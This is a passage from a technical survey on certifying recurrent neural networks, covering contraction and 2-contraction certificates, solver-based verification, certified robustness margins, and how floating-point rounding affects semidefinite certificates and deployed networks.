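A latch can satisfy a weaker guarantee than global contraction. The simplest such guarantee is regional, like the certificate for Network B on [0.6, 1] under small inputs. That certificate does not cover the moment when a strong input sets the bit.

Linsley, Ashok and colleagues (2020), in *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models*, encourage local contraction during training with a penalty on the Jacobian at the final state. They train networks to trace a contour through a cluttered image and score the overlap between the predicted and true contours, where 1 is perfect. An unconstrained network trained for six steps scored 0.98, but its prediction deteriorated when they ran it on to step 40. Adding the penalty kept the score at 0.98 and prevented this deterioration. With 20 steps, the penalty also raised the score from 0.71 to 0.95 for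 a training method that uses much less computer memory but requires a stable final state.

Here stability helped the network keep its answer, but the network received the image as input at every step. A single rest point that depends on the image is enough for that, and the network doesn't need to retain anything after the input disappears. The penalty also doesn't certify stability, because it pushes each column sum of the Jacobian below 0.9, and entries of opposite sign cancel in such sums. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (−2, 0) has column sums of zero but an eigenvalue of 2.

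k-contraction weakens the requirement in another direction. A 2-contracting system shrinks the area of the small parallelogram that three nearby runs span, and the distance between two of them may grow as long as the area shrinks. In continuous time and the Euclidean norm, it is enough that the two largest eigenvalues of (J + Jᵀ)/2 have a negative sum, bounded away from zero, at every state. Dalin, Ofir and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying k-Contraction without Computing k-Compounds*, recall the main consequence: under a constant input, every bounded run converges to a rest point, and there may be several of them.

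A continuous-time version of Network B shows how this allows memory. Let x′ = −x + tanh(1.5x) and y′ = −y. The first equation has the same three rest points as Network B. Its slope is at most 0.5 and the slope of the second is −1, so the slopes sum to at most −0.5. The system is therefore 2-contracting, although runs that start just either side of x = 0 move apart.

2-contraction allows only limited memory. Two copies of the x equation store two bits, but both slopes are 0.5 at the origin, so the second additive compound of the Jacobian is their sum, 1. Every matrix measure is at least as large as the largest real part of the matrix's eigenvalues, so no norm can prove 2-contraction for this system. The convergence result also assumes a constant input, so it does not show that noise cannot move the state from one rest point to another. Showing that still requires an invariant region.

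Checking 2-contraction directly for a network of n neurons involves a matrix with n(n − 1)/2 rows, or 4,950 for 100 neurons. Dalin and colleagues derive a condition that avoids forming this matrix for Hopfield networks, which people use to store patterns as rest points. *A sufficient condition for 2-contraction of a feedback interconnection* (2024) gives a condition for two systems in a loop and applies it to a neural network. It leaves open how to design a controller that makes a given plant 2-contracting.

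A third option is to accept convergence that is slower than exponential. With zero input, the state of the tanh neuron with weight exactly 1 takes about 15,000 steps to fall from 1 to 0.01, compared with at most 21 for Network A. However, a constant input of just 0.1 removes this slow decay. The state then settles near 0.61, where the slope of the update is about 0.63, and differences between runs disappear within a few dozen steps.

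Line attractors have a similar weakness. *Identifying nonlinear dynamical systems* (2019) describes them as continuous sets of rest points along which the state neither converges nor diverges, so they can store a real number instead of a bit. Park and colleagues object that almost any small change to the weights destroys such a set. A slightly detuned line attractor still decays very slowly, which may be enough for a finite task. They propose storing information in the phase of a stable oscillation instead. A shift in phase neither grows nor fades, so the gradient does not vanish, and the oscillation survives small changes to the weights. But neither a contraction nor a 2-contraction certificate can hold for an oscillating network, because its state never comes to rest.

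### Separating storage from training

*A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) describes a network in which each neuron has two stable states, so it can act as a latch, and is recurrently connected only to itself. The paper reports a strong improvement on time series that need very long memory.

*Revisiting the problem of learning long-term dependencies in recurrent neural networks* (2025), the largest recent test, covers more than 40,000 trained networks and finds evidence against the belief that vanishing or exploding gradients make a network learn long-term dependencies poorly. The learning rate substantially affected whether a network learned them. Some trained networks also behaved in ways that the 1994 picture of stable attractors does not capture. These results weaken the argument that vanishing gradients cause training to fail, but they do not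 affect the window theorem, which concerns what a contracting network can compute, regardless of how its weights were found.

An experiment to settle the dispute would have to vary the required memory and the guarantee separately. In a suitable task, the network receives a bit at the start and reports it after T noisy steps. Researchers would train on delays of up to 100 steps and test on delays of up to 10,000. They would compare networks of equal size with no guarantee, with a regional certificate, and with global contraction at rates from 0.9 to 0.999. The contracting networks should use a flexible certificate, such as the one behind recurrent equilibrium networks, because Miller and Hardt's LSTM condition was so strict that it made the result hard to interpret.

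Each network should also be trained both from random weights and from weights set by hand to solve the task. If training fails from random weights but keeps the hand-set solution, the obstacle is learning. If training cannot keep that solution, or no solution exists within the constraint, the obstacle is the guarantee. The window theorem already predicts that a globally contracting network with noise in its output must fail beyond some delay, so the synthetic task would mainly measure the delay and sensitivity at which it fails.

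Natural tasks need a different measurement because their memory requirements aren't known in advance. One can take the best unconstrained network, replace all input older than k steps with unrelated input, and record the drop in accuracy for each k. Miller and Hardt ran nearly the same test on one-layer networks for text and music, and their truncation curves flattened out within tens of steps. Repeating the test on tasks with known distant dependencies, such as long documents or months of plant data, would give a value of k to compare with the windows that certified networks can reach.

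## What certificates and solvers can each state, and how loosely

The effect of old inputs on a contracting network decays at a known rate, so a claim about its last k steps approximately covers its whole history. Solvers work well on claims about a few steps, and a certificate gives the decay rate. Used alone, the two methods support different claims, and a bound that is exact for one purpose can be ten times too large for another.

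### Seven kinds of claim

| Claim | What a certificate proves | What a solver proves |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the same input converge | A rate for all starting states and inputs, for all time | That the gap between two copies of the network falls below a set size within T steps |
| Gain | An upper bound for sequences of every length | The largest output change over T steps when each input change is limited |
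| State bounds | A set, usually an ellipsoid, that the state never leaves | The reachable set for T steps, or a box that one step cannot leave, which then holds for all time |
| An output stays below a threshold | The claim for all time, if the state bound is tight enough | The claim for T steps, or for all time if the solver confirms an invariant |
| Classification unchanged near a given sequence | A safe perturbation size, computed from the margin between scores | The claim for that sequence, at its own length |
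| One event happens before another | Nothing directly | The claim for T steps |
| A counterexample exists | Nothing | An explicit input sequence of at most T steps |

Unlike the other certificates, RNN-SDP covers only a chosen sequence length. The solver entries assume an exact encoding, which ReLU networks allow.

Some requirements concern the order of events, for example that a controller must not open a valve before the pressure has dropped below a limit. A solver can encode this directly for an unrolled network, since every step has its own variables. It searches for a step at which the valve opens although the pressure has been too high at every step so far. The one-step method of Jacoby and colleagues is less suited to this, because in its basic form it imposes the same linear constraints at every step. Adding a state that records whether the pressure has dropped yet gets around this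 restriction. The claim then concerns a single step of the enlarged system, and an invariant can prove it for all time. But the added state is a latch, like Network B, so no contraction LMI can certify the enlarged system.

### Failed proofs and counterexamples

If an LMI has no solution, no quadratic storage function with the chosen multipliers can prove that the network has the property. The network may still have it, as the one-neuron network with a bias of 3 does.

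When a complete verifier fails to prove a property, it returns a counterexample that an engineer can train on. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) notes that such counterexamples also speed up training when the certificate is itself a neural network.

Many verifiers are not complete in practice. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". Like an infeasible LMI, "unknown" doesn't settle whether the property holds. More computing time may resolve an "unknown", but an infeasible LMI stays infeasible until someone changes the multipliers or the storage function.

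### From a gain to an unchanged label

A classifier outputs one score per label and picks the largest. Let m be the margin, the difference between the best score and the runner-up. If the scores change by a vector Δy, the difference between any two of them changes by at most √2|Δy|, with equality when the two scores move by equal amounts in opposite directions and the others stay put. The change at one step cannot exceed the norm of all the output changes together, which is at most γ‖Δu‖, where ‖Δu‖ is the square root of the perturbation's total energy. So the label cannot change if

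√2 γ ‖Δu‖ < m.

The certified radius in the ℓ2 norm is m/(√2γ). For a general ℓp norm, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) replaces √2 with 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the factor is 2 in the ℓ∞ norm. Computing the gain γ takes one semidefinite program, and after that each new sequence needs only one run of the network to find m. A verifier must solve a new problem for every sequence. Both methods guarantee that the label is stable, but a stable label can still be wrong, as Brau and colleagues point out.

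In the speaker-recognition queries of Jacoby and colleagues, each of 40 input coordinates could change by 0.01 at each of up to 20 steps. Over 20 steps, the total norm is 0.01 × √800 ≈ 0.28 and the formula's condition becomes m > 0.4γ, so a network with a gain of 10 would need a margin above 4. At 180 steps, the longest sequence in their tests, the condition is m > 1.2γ.

Two changes can reduce the required margin. If the classifier averages its scores over the T steps before it decides, the average changes by at most γ‖Δu‖/√T. The growth with length then cancels out, so a gain of 10 requires a margin of about 0.9 for any number of steps. The second change is to bound the gain from the input to the difference of two scores, which avoids the factor √2 and ignores changes that the two scores share. With 20 speakers this takes 190 semidefinite programs, one for each pair.

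A tighter gain bound does not help much if the margins are small. Brau and colleagues stress that training must push the decision boundary away from the data, because ordinary training is not designed to do so.

### Energy bounds and peak bounds

If each input to Network A, xₜ₊₁ = tanh(0.8xₜ + uₜ), changes by at most 0.01 over 100 steps, the ℓ2 norm of the whole perturbation is at most 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. With an ℓ2 gain of 5, the state can then change by at most 0.5. The contraction argument gives a tighter limit of 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05, which holds for any number of steps.

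The gain bound is nearly tight for energy. A constant change of 0.01 moves the state by almost 0.05 at nearly every step, and 100 state changes of that size have a norm of about 0.5. The bound is loose when used to limit the change at a single step, because it covers the sum of the squared changes over all 100 steps.

A certificate for the last output gives a tighter bound. The storage function 0.36Δx² from the discussion of RNN-SDP bounds the last state change by 5/3 times the perturbation's norm, which gives 0.17. This bound still grows with √T and exceeds the contraction bound after nine steps. The state change could reach 0.17 only if the perturbation grew towards the end of the sequence, to about 0.06 at the last step, which is six times the permitted size. Hamelbeck and Schiffer found worst cases of this kind when they searched their tank models. In the example they plot, the two input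 sequences differ only near the end of the 100 steps.

The comparison reverses when the input changes by δ at a single unknown step. The energy certificate then limits the later state change to 1.67δ, while the peak bound allows 5δ. The true limit is δ. In larger networks, the contraction bound also includes the constant K, which can be far above 1 when the certificate's ellipsoid is elongated. With K = 10 and γ = L/(1 − α), where L is the sensitivity of the update to its input, the energy bound is smaller for the first 100 steps.

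A peak bound suits persistent sensor noise, and an energy bound suits rare disturbances. Solvers can take either, but they handle limits on each coordinate much more easily than a limit on total energy, because the coordinate limits are linear constraints.

### Four sources of looseness

A certified bound can exceed the sensitivity an engineer observes for four reasons. The description of the activation may admit functions the network does not use, and a quadratic storage function may not fit the network's behavior. A better proof can reduce the looseness from these two sources without changing the claim. The claim itself may also require the bound to hold for every state and input, and for the worst signal of a given size, and the gap due to these requirements remains in any proof of the same claim.

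Network A shows the difference between the two groups. Around a constant input of 1, input changes of up to 0.01 per step move its state by about 0.0013, while the global energy bound over 100 steps is 0.5. The bound is roughly 400 times larger because the energy measure contributes a factor of ten and global validity a factor of forty. The proof adds no looseness, since the gain of 5 is exact.

The way to reduce looseness from the activation depends on whether the claim is about one run or compares two. For one run, multipliers that couple neurons and time steps reduced the ordinary gain bound of the two-neuron ReLU loop from 14.22 to 1.136, but they required a larger storage function. Most of those couplings are invalid for comparing two runs, and the complete set of incremental constraints is impractical beyond a few neurons.

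The test remains an LMI if the storage function also includes past signals or integrals of the activations. If the measure of distance varies freely with the state, as it had to for the one-unit GRU, the condition becomes an inequality to check at every state. Li and colleagues' verifier is designed to check such inequalities over a box of states, for any function composed of standard operations, such as V(x) − V(f(x)). It computes a linear function that lies below the expression everywhere in the box, then checks whether the linear function's minimum, which is at a corner of the box, is positive. If not, it splits the box and repeats, processing tens of thousands of boxes in parallel on a graphics card.

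Their example checks whether V(f(x)) − V(x) + 0.1V(x) stays below 10⁻⁶ for every state whose two coordinates lie between −2 and 2. The tolerance is needed because the expression is exactly zero at the rest point, so the proof shows only that V falls to about 10⁻⁵, not to zero. The proof also covers only runs that stay in the box, so one must find a level set of V inside it. For recurrent networks, the main obstacle is the number of pieces the box is split into. With 20 hidden units, halving every side once gives about a million pieces.

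A certificate that holds only in a region can use narrower slope ranges, but it requires a proof that the state stays in that region. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) certifies constraints on a whole feed-forward network over a region of interest, and uses them to estimate its local Lipschitz constant sharply and to analyze feedback loops. Narrower slope ranges had a negligible benefit for the tank models but would help a network with saturated neurons much more.

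Restricting the claim to a smaller set of signals, such as peak-limited perturbations or the neighborhood of one recorded sequence, can exclude worst-case signals. The proof then does not cover signals outside that set, and a proof for one recorded sequence must be repeated for each new one.

Solvers are also loose, unless they encode a ReLU network exactly for a fixed number of steps. Bound propagation is loose because errors accumulate over time, and invariant methods are loose because of the shape of the invariant.

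### Nobody seems to have compared them directly

No published study appears to run a semidefinite certificate and a complete solver on the same recurrent network. Zhang and Xu review stability analysis and reachability analysis of recurrent networks as separate bodies of work. Hamelbeck and Schiffer come closest to a two-sided test, but their lower bound comes from gradient ascent rather than a complete solver. Running a complete solver on a few short sequences would have shown how much of the gap between their two bounds was due to the certificate.

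For feed-forward networks, *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, ranks semidefinite methods between linear programming and relaxations that treat several neurons jointly, but it recommends complete verification or linear relaxations over semidefinite programs. It reports that general Lipschitz bounds could certify useful robustness only against ℓ2 perturbations. The ranking may not carry over to recurrent networks, because an LMI with a storage function has the same size for every sequence length, while the methods in the survey grow with network depth.

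### A solver for the recent past and a rate for the rest

Miller and Hardt's finite-window theorem replaces a contracting network with a copy that depends only on the last k inputs. The theorem also extends a solver's proof for k steps to all time.

Suppose the network starts at zero, its state never exceeds R in size, and the distance between any two runs with equal inputs shrinks as Kλᵗ. Let M bound the sensitivity of the output to the state. The proof that the output stays below c for all permitted inputs has three parts.

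1. For every length from 1 to k − 1, the solver proves that the output at the last step is below c. These runs are short enough to check directly, so they need no safety margin.
2. For length k, the solver proves that the output is at most c − ε.
3. The certificate gives K, λ and R, and one checks that M K λᵏ R < ε.

For any step t > k, we can compare the network with a copy that starts from zero at step t − k and receives the same last k inputs. Their states differ by at most R at step t − k and by at most KλᵏR at step t. The copy's output is at most c − ε by the second part, so the network's output is below c.

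If the network stays at zero under zero input, and zero is a permitted input, the separate checks for sequences shorter than k steps are unnecessary. A shorter sequence gives the same output as the k-step sequence made by adding zeros to its start, so the query for length k already covers it. A network with biases usually needs the separate checks.

For example, suppose we want to prove that the state of Network A never exceeds 0.45 when its inputs are at most 0.1. The ellipsoid test proves only a bound of 0.5. With k = 10, the largest state the solver finds from a zero start is 0.379, which leaves a margin of ε = 0.071. Older inputs add at most 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.054, which is less than ε, so the 0.45 bound holds for all time.

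For one neuron, a quicker method is to have a solver confirm in a single step that the interval from −0.45 to 0.45 is invariant. Small boxes are not invariant in networks that rotate their state, such as the earlier two-neuron example, but the window argument still works for that example because it requires only the network's contraction rate of 0.9.

Every k-step run of the copy is a real run of the network, so any run the solver finds whose output reaches c is a counterexample. If the solver finds only outputs between c − ε and c, one can lengthen the window, which reduces the ε needed, and run the solver again. For a ReLU network with a contraction certificate and a complete solver, this procedure must end unless the worst-case output over all lengths equals c exactly. No such procedure exists for recurrent networks in general.

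For a classification near a given sequence, the window can be shorter. The copy starts from the state that the network reaches at step t − k on the unperturbed sequence. If each input changes by at most δ, changes before the window can move the true state at most KLδ/(1 − λ) from this starting state. In Network A with δ = 0.01, their effect at step t is at most 0.05 × 0.8ᵏ. A window of eight steps brings this below 0.01, whereas the general argument needs 21. A sequence shorter than k steps fits inside the window, so it needs no allowance for earlier inputs.

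The starting state can also be a variable constrained to an invariant set. This constraint covers the effect of older inputs, so no ε is needed, but the solver has n more unknowns. The contraction rate still predicts how long the window must be before the starting state stops mattering.

The difficulty is the size of the window. A ReLU network with eight neurons needs 21 steps, or 168 neuron copies, at λ = 0.8, and 459 steps, or 3,672 copies, at λ = 0.99. A constant K of 10 adds 22 steps at λ = 0.9. Some verification results at comparable lengths are discouraging. On pen-stroke sequences of 45 steps, the refinement method of Lin and Hong completed 16 of 50 previously failed proofs for a network with 16 tanh neurons, but only one for a network with 128.

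Certificates support other checks in a similar way. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) uses the ℓ∞ matrix measure to bound the error of computed reachable sets. Bonassi and colleagues describe a statistical test of whether a recurrent model's outputs stay within the range the plant can produce. The test checks a finite random sample of the infinitely many input sequences over a fixed horizon. They consider it viable only if both plant and model are ISS, a property that includes bounded reachable sets.

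### Which method for which size

An unrolled query must be run again for every sequence. At PROVER's published speeds, verifying 1,000 images would take 4 to 15 hours. A single LMI solution would cover all of them if its radius were large enough to be useful.

A benchmark could settle where each approach stops being worthwhile. It would run ReLU networks with 4, 16, 64 and 256 hidden units, some with ordinary training and some with built-in contraction, on sequences of 10 to 1,000 steps. For each method, it would record the largest per-step change to each input that is certified to leave the label unchanged. The methods would be a gain converted through the margin, a peak bound, bound propagation with branching, a complete solver where it finishes, and the window argument. A gradient attack would give an upper limit on the largest safe change, and an infeasible LMI would count as a certified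 change of zero.

Existing results suggest that complete solvers would do better for a handful of neurons and short sequences, and that LMIs would be the only practical choice for 64 units and 1,000 steps. Results between these sizes are hard to predict. If the LMI's certified change at 64 units came within a factor of two of the change found by the attack, few users would need a solver for this claim. If it were fifty times smaller, the benchmark should include reruns of the LMI with regional slope bounds and then with a peak bound in place of the gain, to show which closes more of the difference.

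## Can a certificate from a floating-point solver be trusted?

Semidefinite solvers and most neural network verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, which in double precision rounds every result to about 16 significant digits. Proving a gain bound requires a matrix that is exactly semidefinite, but a "feasible" result from a solver means only that its answer violates the constraints by less than some tolerance. Turning such an answer into a proof usually takes little computation if the certificate leaves some room for error.

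### What "feasible" means

*A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations* (Martin-Dorel and Roux, 2017) describes how most SDP solvers work. The solver starts from a positive definite matrix, such as the identity, that does not satisfy the problem's equations. It then changes the matrix step by step to reduce the error in the equations while keeping it positive definite, and stops when the error is small enough, typically around 10⁻⁸. A linear matrix inequality (LMI) enters such a solver as an equation between the LMI's matrix and an extra positive semidefinite matrix. An error of 10⁻⁸ in that equation may leave the LMI's matrix with a slightly negative eigenvalue.

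In a talk on the same work, Roux (2022), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, shows how this can go wrong. A loop replaces x₁ by x₁x₂ and then x₂ by the negative of the new x₁, starting anywhere within 1.5 of the origin. Numerical optimization returned the invariant p ≥ 0 with

p = 1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 5×10⁻⁷(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴).

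A run from x₁ = x₂ = 1.06 refutes it, although the optimizer gave no warning. After three passes, both variables have size 1.59 and p is about −2.4.

### Network A with and without room

For Network A, xₜ₊₁ = tanh(0.8xₜ + uₜ), the certificate from the gain test has P = λ = 5. With the sign reversed, and in the order Δx, Δw, Δu, the matrix that must be positive semidefinite is

```
[  4   −4    0  ]
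[ −4    5   −5  ]
[  0   −5    γ² ]
```

A symmetric matrix is positive definite exactly when its leading minors, the determinants of its upper left blocks, are all positive. Here they are 4, 4 and 4γ² − 100. At γ = 5 the last one is zero, so the matrix is singular. Any change to P or λ, however small, makes this determinant negative, so these values are the only valid certificate for that gain, and a solver would have to return both exactly.

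The claim is also fragile because binary arithmetic cannot represent 0.8 exactly. The nearest double-precision number is larger by about 4×10⁻¹⁷, so the stored network has a gain of about 5 + 10⁻¹⁵, which exceeds the claimed bound of 5.

At γ² = 26, or γ ≈ 5.1, the minors are 4, 4 and 4, and anyone can check them with integers. The quadratic form is then

4(Δx − Δw)² + (Δw − 5Δu)² + Δu²,

which is plainly positive unless all three differences are zero. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix is about 0.019, far above any solver tolerance.

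### From an answer to a proof

The first remedy is to require the matrix's smallest eigenvalue to be at least some positive margin, such as 10⁻⁴, although the certificate only needs the matrix to be positive semidefinite. For Network A, this margin raises the gain bound only to about 5.0005.

The next step is to round P and Λ to short decimals or fractions and discard the solver's other output. The LMI's matrix is a formula in the weights, P, Λ and γ², so one can recompute it exactly from the rounded values, which leaves no equation for rounding to violate. One can also choose γ² after rounding. The rounded values P = 5.001 and λ = 4.999 no longer certify a gain of 5, but they certify γ² = 25.00003, a gain of about 5.000003. Choosing γ² this way works for any network if the matrix's block for Δx and Δw is positive definite.

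What remains is to check that one matrix is positive definite. There are several ways to do this:

- **Exact elimination.** Gaussian elimination in fractions gives the pivots, which must all be positive. For Network A at γ² = 26 they are 4, 1 and 1. The drawback, as Martin-Dorel and Roux note, is that the fractions can grow very long in large matrices.
- **Interval arithmetic.** The same elimination runs on intervals that are certain to contain the exact values, and succeeds if every pivot's interval lies above zero. The intervals widen as the elimination proceeds.
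- **Cholesky with an error bound.** Rump (2006), in *Verification of Positive Definiteness*, subtracts a small constant c from each diagonal entry and runs an ordinary floating-point Cholesky decomposition, which writes a matrix as RᵀR and fails if it needs the square root of a negative number. If the decomposition finishes, the original matrix is positive definite, because c covers every possible rounding error.

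Rump's check requires one decomposition, which takes much less computation than solving the SDP. For Network A at γ² = 26, c is about 1.6×10⁻¹⁴. Martin-Dorel and Roux estimate that c stays below 10⁻¹⁰ for matrices with up to 1,000 rows and entries of ordinary size. They also proved the check correct in the Coq proof assistant and made it run there, so users don't have to trust the program that performs it.

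Wang, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesizing Basic Semialgebraic Invariants by Semidefinite Programming*, applied the round-then-check method to a program loop. Their solver returned the invariant x² − 1.9999999999993848y² − 3.959980272907701 ≤ 0. They guessed that the coefficient of y² should be −2, shortened the constant to 3.95998, and confirmed the result with the SMT solver Z3.

### Equality constraints

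Some certificates do contain equations. If the storage function is a polynomial of higher degree, one proves that it is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, and the coefficients on both sides must agree. Martin-Dorel and Roux use the example

2x₁⁴ + 2x₁³x₂ − x₁²x₂² + 5x₂⁴ = zᵀQz,  z = (x₁², x₂², x₁x₂).

Both x₁²·x₂² and (x₁x₂)² produce the term x₁²x₂², so Q must satisfy 2Q₁₂ + Q₃₃ = −1. The matrix with rows (2, −2, 1), (−2, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 3) satisfies this equation, and it is positive definite because its leading principal minors, 2, 6 and 13, are all positive.

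Suppose the solver returns Q₃₃ = 3.0000003 instead of 3, so the equation is off by 3×10⁻⁷. Projection moves Q to the nearest matrix that satisfies the equation by splitting the error equally among the three entries involved, Q₁₂, Q₂₁ and Q₃₃. The projected matrix has Q₁₂ = Q₂₁ = −2.0000001 and Q₃₃ = 3.0000002. It satisfies the equation exactly and is still positive definite.

Martin-Dorel and Roux's decomposition of this polynomial uses Q₁₂ = −3 and Q₃₃ = 5, which gives a singular matrix. The same error and the same projection change its determinant from zero to −2.8×10⁻⁶, so the proof fails even though the polynomial is a sum of squares.

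For large matrices, Martin-Dorel and Roux skip the projection. They measure the largest error δ in the equations and check that Q − sδI is positive definite, where s is the number of rows. An s × s symmetric matrix with entries of at most δ in absolute value has eigenvalues of at most sδ in absolute value, so the exact solution near Q must also be positive definite. With 1,000 rows and δ = 10⁻⁸, the smallest eigenvalue of Q must exceed 10⁻⁵.

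### Problems with no room at all

All these methods need a strictly feasible point, meaning a solution whose matrix is positive definite, not merely semidefinite. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2013), in *Certification of Bounds of Non-linear Functions*, state that rounding and projection fail without one, and mention only a partial workaround. Monniaux (2009), in *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach*, showed that the usual translation of polynomial inequalities into SDPs generally produces problems with no strictly feasible point.

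The lack of a strictly feasible certificate is less common for recurrent networks. If a network has a strict contraction certificate, then every gain bound above the best one has a strictly feasible certificate, because averaging a best certificate with a strict one for a larger gain gives a strict one in between. The tanh neuron with weight exactly 1 has no strictly feasible certificate. The gap between any two of its runs never grows, but the matrix in the LMI that proves this has determinant −(P − λ)², so the LMI holds only if P = λ exactly. Substituting λ for P before solving removes the difficulty, and the certificate becomes λ(Δx − Δw)². However, the gap can grow if the weight is even slightly above 1. More generally, Rump points out that testing a singular matrix for semidefiniteness is ill-posed, because an arbitrarily small change in the data can change the answer from yes to no.

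Rounding can also fail on degenerate problems, because some have no rational solution. For example, the matrices with rows (1, x), (x, 2) and with rows (x, 2), (2, 2x) are both positive semidefinite only if x = √2, since the first requires x² ≤ 2 and the second requires x > 0 and x² ≥ 2.

*Certifying Solutions of Degenerate Semidefinite Programs* (Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata, 2024) gives a method for such cases that does not assume a rational solution. The method uses the solver's approximate answer to infer which eigenvalues should be zero. It then sets up polynomial equations that require the matrix to satisfy the constraints and have that many zero eigenvalues, and fixes some of the matrix's entries at their approximate values. If the approximation is close enough to a solution of the highest possible rank, the equations have an isolated exact solution nearby, which computer algebra can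 find. The method certified many instances on which a purely symbolic method failed, but such exact algebra remains far slower than numerical solvers on large problems.

### Exact certificates and a verified solver

Two works from November 2026 address the gap from opposite ends. Henrion, Ibrahim and Magron (2026), in *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules*, repair a solver's answer at the cost of a slightly weaker bound. In their smallest example, the claim is that x ≥ −1 on the interval from −1 to 1. The exact proof is

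x + 1 = ½(1 + x)² + ½(1 − x²).

If the last ½ is rounded to 0.4999, the remaining polynomial 0.5001 + x + 0.4999x² is not a sum of squares, because its Gram matrix has determinant −10⁻⁸. Adding 10⁻⁸(1 + x²) makes it one, and the proof then shows x ≥ −1 − 2×10⁻⁸. The method works even when the solution is singular, but its assumptions imply that the problem has a strictly feasible point. It applies to sums of squares on sets such as balls and boxes, so it would suit a polynomial storage function on a bounded region better than it would suit the basic LMI.

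*Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (Hart, 2026) verifies the solver instead of its answers. Hart wrote an SDP solver in Rust and directed the language model Claude to write almost 18,000 lines of machine-checked proof. To Hart's knowledge, it is the first verified SDP solver. The proof doesn't show that the solver ever stops, but if it stops and reports success, the proof guarantees that the errors in the constraints are small and bounds how negative the eigenvalues of the user's matrix can be.

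It also assumes that floating-point operations give exact real results, so it doesn't account for rounding. Even without that assumption, it would guarantee only approximate feasibility. A user who asks for a margin larger than the stated error gets a valid certificate in exact arithmetic, but would still need Rump's check on a real machine. With that check, an unverified solver does just as well, because a wrong answer fails the check.

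It is unclear whether anyone has checked a published certificate for a recurrent network in this way. La Bella and colleagues' Coq proofs concern the sector of the activation, not the matrix inequality. In a close precedent, *Computer-Assisted Proofs for Lyapunov Stability via Sums of Squares Certificates* (2020), Devadze, Magron and Streif compute Lyapunov functions for polynomial systems, convert them to exact sums of squares and verify these in the proof assistant Minlog. Their conversion reserves a small margin before solving, uses it to absorb the numerical error, and retries with higher precision if that fails. They prove that it terminates if a strictly feasible solution exists. The LMI for a tanh network should be easier to check, because the slope restriction has already replaced tanh, leaving only one matrix to verify.

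### The deployed network rounds too

Even an exact certificate describes a network that computes with real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds at every step. Contraction limits the effect of rounding, because a rounding error acts like a small change of input and the earlier argument for input changes applies. If ρ is the contraction rate and each computed step differs from the exact one by at most δ, the computed run stays within δ/(1 − ρ) of an exact run from the same starting state. For Network A with δ = 10⁻⁷, about what single precision gives, the error is at most 5×10⁻⁷ however long the network runs.

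This bound applies to errors measured in the distance in which the network contracts. If that distance is √(ΔxᵀPΔx), converting to Euclidean distance multiplies the bound by the square root of the ratio of P's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. The bound also weakens as the contraction rate ρ approaches 1. At ρ = 0.999, half precision, with an error of about 0.0005 per step, gives a bound of 0.5 on the total error.

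Rounding removes the incremental ℓ2 gain in its strict form, because two nearly identical inputs can fall on different sides of a rounding threshold and give outputs that differ by a whole rounding step. For Network A, the bound on the output change over T steps becomes 5‖Δu‖ + 10⁻⁶√T, since each of the two runs may be off by 5×10⁻⁷ at every step. After a million steps the extra term is only 0.001.

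Without contraction, a rounding error may determine which state the network reaches. If the inputs should bring the state of Network B to exactly zero but rounding leaves it at 10⁻⁷, the error acts like a tiny pulse, and with no further input the state grows to near 0.858 after about 40 steps. Once the state is inside [0.6, 1], the regional contraction rate of 0.84 limits the error to about 6δ.

### Rounded weights

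Exporting a network often changes its weights, and a certificate for the old weights may not hold for the new ones. Storing 0.8 in single precision gives about 0.800000012, which raises the gain of Network A to 5.0000003. Rounding the weight to four binary places gives 0.8125 and a gain of 5.33, which also exceeds the bound of 5.1.

The safest approach is to run the definiteness check on the exported weights, with the same P and Λ. Rump's method can also cover a range of matrices in one check by subtracting a little more from the diagonal. For Network A at γ² = 26, it certifies every weight within about 0.0037 of 0.8, which includes any rounding of 0.8 to eight binary places.

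Direct parameterizations need this check too. A recurrent equilibrium network is guaranteed to be contracting for every choice of its free numbers only in exact arithmetic. The construction inverts the matrix E, and if E is nearly singular, rounding errors in the weights can be large. It also adds a small term εI to keep H = XᵀX + εI positive definite. In single precision, adding 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives 1, so a term of that size can be lost to rounding. The one-neuron example that reproduced Network A avoids this problem because the smallest eigenvalue of its H is about 0.125, but training can push H much closer to singular. The free numbers also determine P and Λ, so checking the final weights does not require solving an SDP.

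### Solver-based verifiers

Solver-based verifiers have the same weakness, although they seem to give a yes or no answer. Mixed-integer solvers commonly accept a binary variable within 10⁻⁵ or so of 0 or 1. In the ReLU encoding, the constraint w ≤ uδ is meant to force w = 0 when δ = 0. If u = 1000 and the solver accepts δ = 10⁻⁵ as zero, a neuron treated as off can still output 0.01. This may produce a false counterexample, which can be detected by running the network on that input.

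A false proof is more serious than a false counterexample, because there is no input to run through the network as a check. A verifier discards a branch when its computed bound rules out a violation there. If that bound comes out at +10⁻⁹ but the true value is −10⁻⁹, the verifier may discard a branch that contains a counterexample. Bound propagation avoids this if it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. When a linear program rules out a branch, its dual solution gives nonnegative weights that combine the constraints into a contradiction, which one can check in exact rational arithmetic. The complete proof needs one such set of weights for every branch, whereas an LMI certificate is a single matrix.

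A margin in the property itself covers most of these errors. The window argument proved that the state of Network A never exceeds 0.45 when its inputs are at most 0.1, with about 0.017 of its allowance left over. That is enough to cover both a solver tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and the 5×10⁻⁷ by which the deployed network can drift from the exact one.

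## Selective state-space models and attention

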